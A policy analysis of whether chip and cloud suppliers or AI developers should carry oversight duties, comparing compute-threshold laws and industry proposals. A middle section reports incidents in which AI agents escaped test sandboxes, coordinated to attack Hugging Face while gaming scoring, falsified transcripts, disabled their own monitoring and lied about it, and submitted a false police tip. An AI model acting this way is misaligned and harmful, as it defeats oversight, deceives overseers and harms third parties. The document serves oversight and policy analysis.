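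Z.AI built its latest model, GLM-5.4, on a model with 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a downloadable model of that size fits on ten H100s. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter lowers the quality somewhat but cuts the number to five. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need 25 H100s, or 13 if compressed, plus some memory for its working data. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, 25 H100s cost $1,200 a day, which no cloud company would consider an unusual order.

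A company can also distill a model whose developer keeps the weights secret, then publish the student model's weights for anyone to download for free. Anthropic says distillation lets companies build models that approach the frontier without proportionally robust safeguards. In February, it warned that if companies publish such models, the abilities spread beyond any single government's control.

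After a company publicly releases a closed model with a dangerous ability, a regulator would have to act before a similar model becomes available for anyone to download. Enforcement can be slow. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed about 17 months after inspecting its sites.

### How much copying can achieve

Defenders of supplier monitoring can reply that a developer who copies a model's abilities still needs compute. Distilled models usually perform worse than their teacher models, as DeepSeek's student model did. They need a strong base model, and serving them to the public takes many chips.

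Recent news from China supports this reply. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new American limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If distillation had made chips unimportant, losing them would not delay Moonshot so much. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but they fit Anthropic's argument that distillation at scale requires advanced chips.

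The reply is strongest for companies that want to compete near the frontier, because they still have to train large base models and serve many users, which suppliers can notice. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model from earlier would need about 5,800 H100s at 40% utilization to give 100 million ordinary answers a day.

It is much weaker for someone who wants to misuse a single ability. Such a person can download a base model instead of training one, and does not need to serve the public. The 13 H100s that hold the same trillion-parameter model could produce more than 200,000 answers a day. Anthropic found that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. Tests of the teacher, which its developer can run before release, would give the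 earliest warning of what such a student might do.

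## What only the developer can show a regulator

Anthropic found the distillation campaigns in its own logs, where no chip supplier could have seen them. Four other events from 2026 test more broadly how much a regulator would depend on the developer. Three involve AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. The fourth is an outside assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

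### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI later let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had made contact through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

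To a data center operator, this would have looked like a small amount of ordinary inference. If each agent ran a trillion-parameter model at 50 tokens a second, all 1,200 together would perform:

1,200 × 50 × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

That takes 300 H100s at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips are often much less efficient when generating text, but even 3,000 H100s would be less than 0.2% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

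The victim, Hugging Face, saw more. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how the company spotted the intrusion in its own security data and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the intrusion but did not know which model they used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It linked its own agents to the incident on July 20, after finding Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Identifying the culprit therefore took records from both the victim and the developer.

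Explaining the attack required records that only OpenAI had. Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. That suggests a problem with the models' training, which better network security would not fix.

OpenAI had relevant evidence weeks earlier but did not act on it effectively:

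- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but decided not to stop the test.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store, and shut it down. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realize how important the message board was.
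- On July 7, hacking tests resumed. Agents reached the internet the next day.

The alert that finally started OpenAI's response, on July 19, came from unusual requests involving the identities that software uses to access other systems. Cloud companies often log such requests, so OpenAI's provider may have had some of the same evidence and might have been able to help. But it would have had to know which requests OpenAI intended.

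### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

An operator can at best use a workload classifier to detect that chips are running a model, not that the model has just changed a monitoring setting. To understand such a change, an investigator would need the original instructions, a record of what each agent did, and the settings before and after.

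The false denial also means that the investigator would need logs the agent could not alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, though only on a small scale. A cloud company could help by storing a copy of the developer's logs where the developer's agents could not reach it. The company would not have to understand the logs, but it would need the developer's consent or a law requiring the arrangement.

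### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, disclosed that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was in the police department's own system, marked as spam. The police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it was unacceptable.

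A single web form would be almost impossible to pick out of a data center's traffic, which is usually encrypted. Even a developer with full transcripts has trouble finding such cases. In an earlier search, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during tests (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

Those tests also show that a developer may not know the conditions of its own tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. An outside partner had built all these evaluations, so a full investigation might need that partner's records as well as Anthropic's.

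Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A regulator could ask for the classifier's alerts instead of hundreds of millions of transcripts, but would then need a way to check how many escapes the classifier misses.

### How far AI is speeding up AI research

The assessment of AI research required even more internal evidence, although it involved no incident. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

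METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

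Suppliers could help rule out one competing explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic had increased its training compute faster than before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident this was not the cause. A regulator could compare Anthropic's compute figures with its cloud companies' records, if all of them took part. Such records would also help independent analysts. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of a jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model, lacked reliable compute estimates to test whether more compute had caused the jump. Anthropic credited human research but withheld the details.

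Compute records contain no test scores, and scores from unreleased models were essential for showing a lasting change in the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been just one sudden jump.

Outsiders can also estimate the speed-up from what a company chooses to publish. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and concise as before. Other METR staff disagreed with the modeling. Suppliers' records could not have settled the dispute, because they do not cover the quality of the code or how researchers spend their time.

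METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgment, but a regulator with the legal power to see the unredacted evidence would not have to.

### Questions and sources of evidence

The table combines these cases with the earlier findings on chip tracking, customer checks and workload classification.

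| Question | Chip makers and data center operators | The developer | Other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and scale of a run | Chip counts, chip-hours, signs of training | Exact compute, parameters, tokens and purpose | Satellite images, public estimates |
| Model behavior | Almost nothing | Test results, transcripts, agents' reasoning | Tests of released models |
| Safeguards | Little, unless they also sell access to the model | Settings, monitoring logs, known failures | Attempts to get around safeguards on released models |
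| Security of weights | Physical security, unusual outgoing traffic | Access rights, security tests, compromised accounts | Stolen copies that come to light |
| Internal use | Total compute, but rarely its purpose | Which staff and agents use which models, and for what | Whistleblowers |
| Incidents | Occasional signs in network or account records | Alerts, transcripts, staff decisions | Victims' logs |

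Suppliers have good evidence on the first question and some on the security of weights, but only clues on the others. A developer, though, may have the evidence without having understood it. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A regulator who asked about that safeguard during the gap could have received a sincere but wrong answer.

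### What a developer might hide

The public knows about these cases largely because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them or let investigators in. A secretive developer might do neither, so supplier records could be the first evidence that it exists.

Cloud companies' records could also expose a false statement. Suppose a developer declares that its largest training run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a cloud company's records show that it trained one model on 60,000 linked H100s for 90 days. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would have performed about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The declaration could be true only if they ran at about 11% of their peak speed. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as repeated failures, but the regulator would know to ask about the discrepancy.

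Promises to stop training or running a model are harder to check. OpenAI reported that on July 25 it stopped all training and inference with the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If a large training run had occupied a whole site, the operator might have noticed it end. But if OpenAI had switched the chips straight to another model, the operator would probably have seen little change. The operator also could not have confirmed that nobody was still using the old model elsewhere.

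METR's work at Anthropic shows why a regulator should not rely only on a developer's own account. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it was misleading about how close Anthropic was to two.

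The difference mattered because Anthropic used the acceleration to decide whether its models needed more precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

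These reviews are good evidence for outside checks but weaker evidence for supplier monitoring. METR found the August problem by reading the private report and other internal data, which no chip maker or cloud company would have.

Voluntary access has limits too. OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and could redact any nonpublic information. The investigators acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, and before the investigators' report came out, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

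### Models kept for internal use

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so outside testers and customers had no chance to notice its behavior. Internal models do get some scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the companies took part voluntarily and the assessment covered only one month.

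Compute data could suggest that such a model exists. If a cloud company reported a completed training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and no new model appeared within, say, six months, a regulator could ask why. The run might have failed, or the developer might still be testing the model or using it to train a smaller one. The data would still be useful, because the developer could not avoid the question simply by not releasing the model.

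This signal would miss variants of a model. On July 19, a second internal OpenAI model broke into the company's systems. OpenAI says the model belongs to the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behavior. Two models can share one expensive first stage of training and still behave differently. A supplier might see one large run and some smaller jobs without knowing how many models they produced or which ones were in use.

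Heavy internal use would also be easy to miss. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,400 H100-equivalents. At the range of efficiencies used in the Hugging Face estimate, that could run 7,000 to 70,000 agents at once. An operator might become suspicious if many chips were generating text and little of it left the data center, but reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data can look the same.

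The operator's data could therefore give a regulator reason to question the developer, but the answer would depend on what the developer knew. If a regulator had asked OpenAI about its internal model in early July, the company's leaders could have answered honestly and still left out the message board, because they did not yet understand its importance.

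## Compute as a trigger for developer duties or a replacement for them

OpenAI's leaders might have answered a regulator's questions in July, but no American law obliged them to let an investigator read the transcripts. A legislature that wants answers has to decide who owes them. It could choose among three designs:

- **Replacement.** Only suppliers have duties. They identify their customers, keep records and report, and the regulator reaches a developer by ordering its suppliers to cut it off.
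- **Trigger.** A developer that trains a model above a compute threshold must declare it, test it and report incidents. Supplier reports expose developers that pass the threshold without declaring it.
- **Developer-first.** Duties depend on a company's revenue or spending, however much compute any one model took. Suppliers have no role.

### One new developer under each design

A hypothetical startup, Alder AI, has no revenue and expects to spend $400 million this year. It rents 40,000 H100s from a neocloud for 90 days to train its first large model. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $173 million.

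If compute monitoring replaces developer duties, the neocloud checks who owns Alder and reports its 86 million chip-hours. The regulator learns that Alder exists and has probably trained something very large, but nobody has to find out what the model can do. The regulator can have the neocloud close Alder's account, but that may achieve little once training is over, because Alder could run the finished model on a few dozen chips elsewhere.

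With a trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP, Alder reaches the threshold on day 73 and must then provide the regulator with tests and incident reports. If Alder says nothing, the neocloud's records still reveal the run. If the neocloud counts every chip-hour at the full 8-bit speed, its count would reach 10²⁶ on day 15, about eight weeks early. The overcount is useful here because it gives the regulator time to ask Alder what it is doing.

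A developer-first law might cover companies with $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Alder has neither, so it would have no duties until it reached one of those thresholds, perhaps a year or more after people started using its model. The law would have covered Google before it switched on any chips, including all its smaller models and everything it kept for internal use.

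### Compute thresholds in law

The laws that use compute thresholds are mostly triggers without the supplier reports.

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI (2023) | 10²⁶ operations for a model, 10²⁰ a second for a cluster | Revoked January 20, 2025 | Developers and whoever held the cluster |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Developers |
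| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | Developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developers |

**The 2023 order** came closest to the full trigger design. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, which would still have missed a model trained with as much compute as AlphaFold 2. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and total computing power. Such a cluster is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at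 40% utilization. A cloud company with a cluster that large would have had to report it even if the company trained no models itself. But it would not have had to report which American customers used the cluster, so the government would still have depended on developers to say who was training what.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Alder would pass that level on day eight, but since it planned the run, it should notify the office before training starts. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The European Commission can also designate a model that nobody declared, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific experts, but only if someone tells it about the model.

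**SB 53** has two tiers. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Alder would fall into the lower tier. As amended, **the RAISE Act** closely follows California's definitions, but it allows 72 hours to report an incident, where California usually allows 15 days.

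The three surviving laws rely on developers to declare themselves, with some help from whistleblowers. None requires a chip designer, fab or cloud company to report on a developer. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to check any customer who wanted enough compute to train a covered model. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

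CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign laws up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding American bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Developers already published safety frameworks, but cloud companies did not routinely tell a government about their largest customers.

### Filtering by model or by company

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They say training compute tracks a general-purpose model's abilities fairly well, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the model cannot yet be tested. Outsiders can check the figure against a cloud company's records. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter.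 Crossing the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the developer needs.

Much of the criticism does not undermine that modest role. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as a way to pick out models for further scrutiny. Ansari accepts them as a pre-screen but points out that the European law and the American order impose no duties on inference. He also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a powerful model below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, enlarge an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

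In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose attaching duties to companies rather than models, using a test such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from how a company works across all its models, including how it guards their parameters and what it does with models it never releases. A rule triggered by one model's training compute is poorly suited to governing these practices. It also goes out of date when developers find ways to improve models with less training, and it gives them a reason to design models that avoid the threshold. Regulating the company has precedent in finance, where supervisors examine a bank as a whole as well as its individual products.

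Three awkward cases show where the filters differ.

| Case | Replacement | Trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | Suppliers see a modest run | No duties | Duties if the company is large |
| Model improved by longer inference | Suppliers notice only heavy use | No duties | Duties if the company is large |
| Rich developer that trains little | Suppliers see many chips but not their purpose | No duties | Duties |

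The trillion-parameter student in the earlier example, distilled by training on text copied from Claude, took 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every general threshold in the table of laws. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes, also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the student would cost about $6.5 million, just enough to count. But the duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute, so a small company could have distilled the same model without taking on any duties. Applying the clause also required knowing where the training text came from.

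Longer inference can improve a model's performance, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP stays below the training-compute threshold however long anyone runs it. A developer-first law does better if the company that trained the model also runs it. If a small company downloads the model and spends heavily on running it, neither approach works, and a supplier would see only an inference customer.

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on experiments and on fine-tuning downloaded models, but its largest training run is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This company could stay below that threshold as well. A developer-first law would cover it from the start, which is appropriate if the company uses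 powerful agents internally but wasteful if it mostly uses its models to rank advertisements.

The company test does better in all three comparisons when the developer is large, but it misses Alder, which the compute test catches. A law could cover developers that meet either test, and it would then miss only those that are both small and below the compute threshold, such as the small distiller. This rule would also cover more companies that do nothing dangerous, and the most detailed industry proposal of 2026 takes the opposite approach.

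### Amodei's proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that laws requiring only transparency from developers were no longer enough. He proposed requiring a qualified third party to test any model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

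The numbers are in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay. A developer is covered only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A covered developer would have to:

- publish a risk report at least every six months, including any internal models that are substantially riskier than its public ones
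- report critical safety incidents within 15 days
- give an independent evaluator its unredacted reports and access to its most capable models, starting within six months of the law's enactment

The framework covers only developers that meet both criteria, so it misses Alder, which meets only the compute test, and the rich company that trains little, which meets only the other. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on abilities may have to replace the FLOP figure as dangerous models get cheaper to train, and it wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. All the duties in this part of the framework fall on developers, and no cloud company would have to tell the agency about a developer that had not reported itself.

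In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei went further and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The first step he proposed was to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

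The investor newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes proposals under which developers would assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. The speed limit is a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build the next one. Amodei proposes that the law set this period at 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has started with 14 days, as Parekh notes in an earlier installment.

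A cloud company could help enforce very little of this. For example, only someone with access to the developer's internal records could check whether the developer had observed a waiting period.

The element on pacing relies even less on suppliers. In September, Amodei considered limiting the compute that developers may use for capabilities research, or blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers blocking models because it rewards developers for making them safer. Chip-hours are no evidence of compliance with that rule, whereas they would have been some evidence of compliance with a compute limit, though developers could have argued about what counts as capabilities research.

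OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, also calling for limits on how capable AI becomes. Parekh observes that it names no role for government and no means of enforcement.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

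*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an accord under which developers should set up internal controls that track dangerous abilities and block cyberattacks, and put a dedicated team in charge of them. An outside auditor should verify that the controls work, and an independent board committee should oversee the team and review the auditor's reports. Several of the companies were already doing some of this.

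The accord is purely developer-first, with no threshold and no regulator. The practices Deutscher lists concern how a developer runs its own company, and none involves reporting on customers, even though Nvidia, a supplier, signed the accord. Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

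### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators who sit in Anthropic's offices and earn a fraction of its salaries would end up applying for jobs there.

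In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges the accusation and replies that Anthropic has long supported well-considered regulation despite it. Anthropic answers some of these points more specifically. In its June framework, it suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, assigning them to developers at random in high-stakes cases, and making them wait before they take a job with a developer. The November essay calls for a law that includes embedded evaluators, which would meet Karpf's objection about state power if Congress agrees.

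On whether the rules would shut out newcomers, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED it was hard to imagine a startup reaching the revenue threshold. WIRED countered that a handful of startups arguably could, now that a competitive frontier model costs billions of dollars to build. Both views are plausible, but a startup with $500 million in revenue can afford an evaluator. The thresholds are better evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small rivals than against Karpf's charge, which is about who writes the rules.

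Others think Anthropic asks for too little. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and says it arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this reply and finds it inadequate, because a bill sent to lawmakers tends to become the starting point for compromise.

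The leaked draft supports the charge of capture more strongly than anything in Amodei's essays, because it shows what the company was ready to accept in private. OpenAI's proposal has a similar slant. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal spells out preemption, the overriding of state laws, much more fully than the definitions of thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. Amodei's November essay opposes broad preemption. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes it as saying that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits.

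Supplier reports would make a regulator less dependent on the companies it oversees, because it could use cloud records to work out which developers should be covered without asking them. The regulator would still need evaluators it could trust to judge the models.

### How many officials each design needs

The original argument for watching suppliers was that developers would become too numerous to oversee. Whether this is true depends on how much work each one takes, which nobody has measured. The following comparison rests on four invented assumptions:

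1. Twenty-five data center operators report to the regulator, and auditing each one occupies one official full time.
2. Suppliers flag every frontier developer and also 50 large customers that turn out to be something else. Checking each takes an official one month.
3. Overseeing one developer directly, with evaluators on site, occupies six officials.
4. Every frontier developer passes the compute threshold. All 5 are big enough for a developer-first law in the first scenario, 12 of 20 in the second and 20 of 100 in the third.

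| Officials needed | 5 developers | 20 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 30 | 31 | 38 |
| Trigger | 60 | 151 | 638 |
| Developer-first | 30 | 72 | 120 |
| Trigger with light duties for small developers | 60 | 107 | 198 |

With five developers, replacing developer duties with supplier audits saves no staff. Auditing the suppliers takes 30 people, as many as putting six officials inside every developer, and the regulator learns far less. Replacement saves staff when there are more developers, because the number of suppliers stays the same. Putting six officials inside every developer would take 120 people for 20 developers and 600 for 100, while the supplier audits would still take 30.

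The full trigger becomes hard to staff somewhere in between. For 53 developers, it would need 350 officials, as many as the 2024 budget provided for at FinCEN. For the 12 organizations on Epoch AI's list of large models, it would need about 102. These results depend heavily on the third assumption. If direct oversight took two officials per developer instead of six, the full trigger would need 238 officials for 100 developers.

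Developer-first needs few officials at 100 developers because it ignores 80 of them, including Alder. The option in the last row of the table also oversees those 80, and needs 78 more officials than developer-first. Developers that pass both tests get six officials each, and those that pass only the compute test get half of one. Half of an official's time would be enough to read a small developer's test results and compare its declared compute with its cloud company's records, but not to repeat the tests. A regulator would therefore need a rule for moving a small developer up to full oversight when its results looked alarming, and enough spare evaluators to act on it. Licensed private evaluators, as Amodei suggests, could do some of this work in place of government staff, though someone would still have to find and train them.
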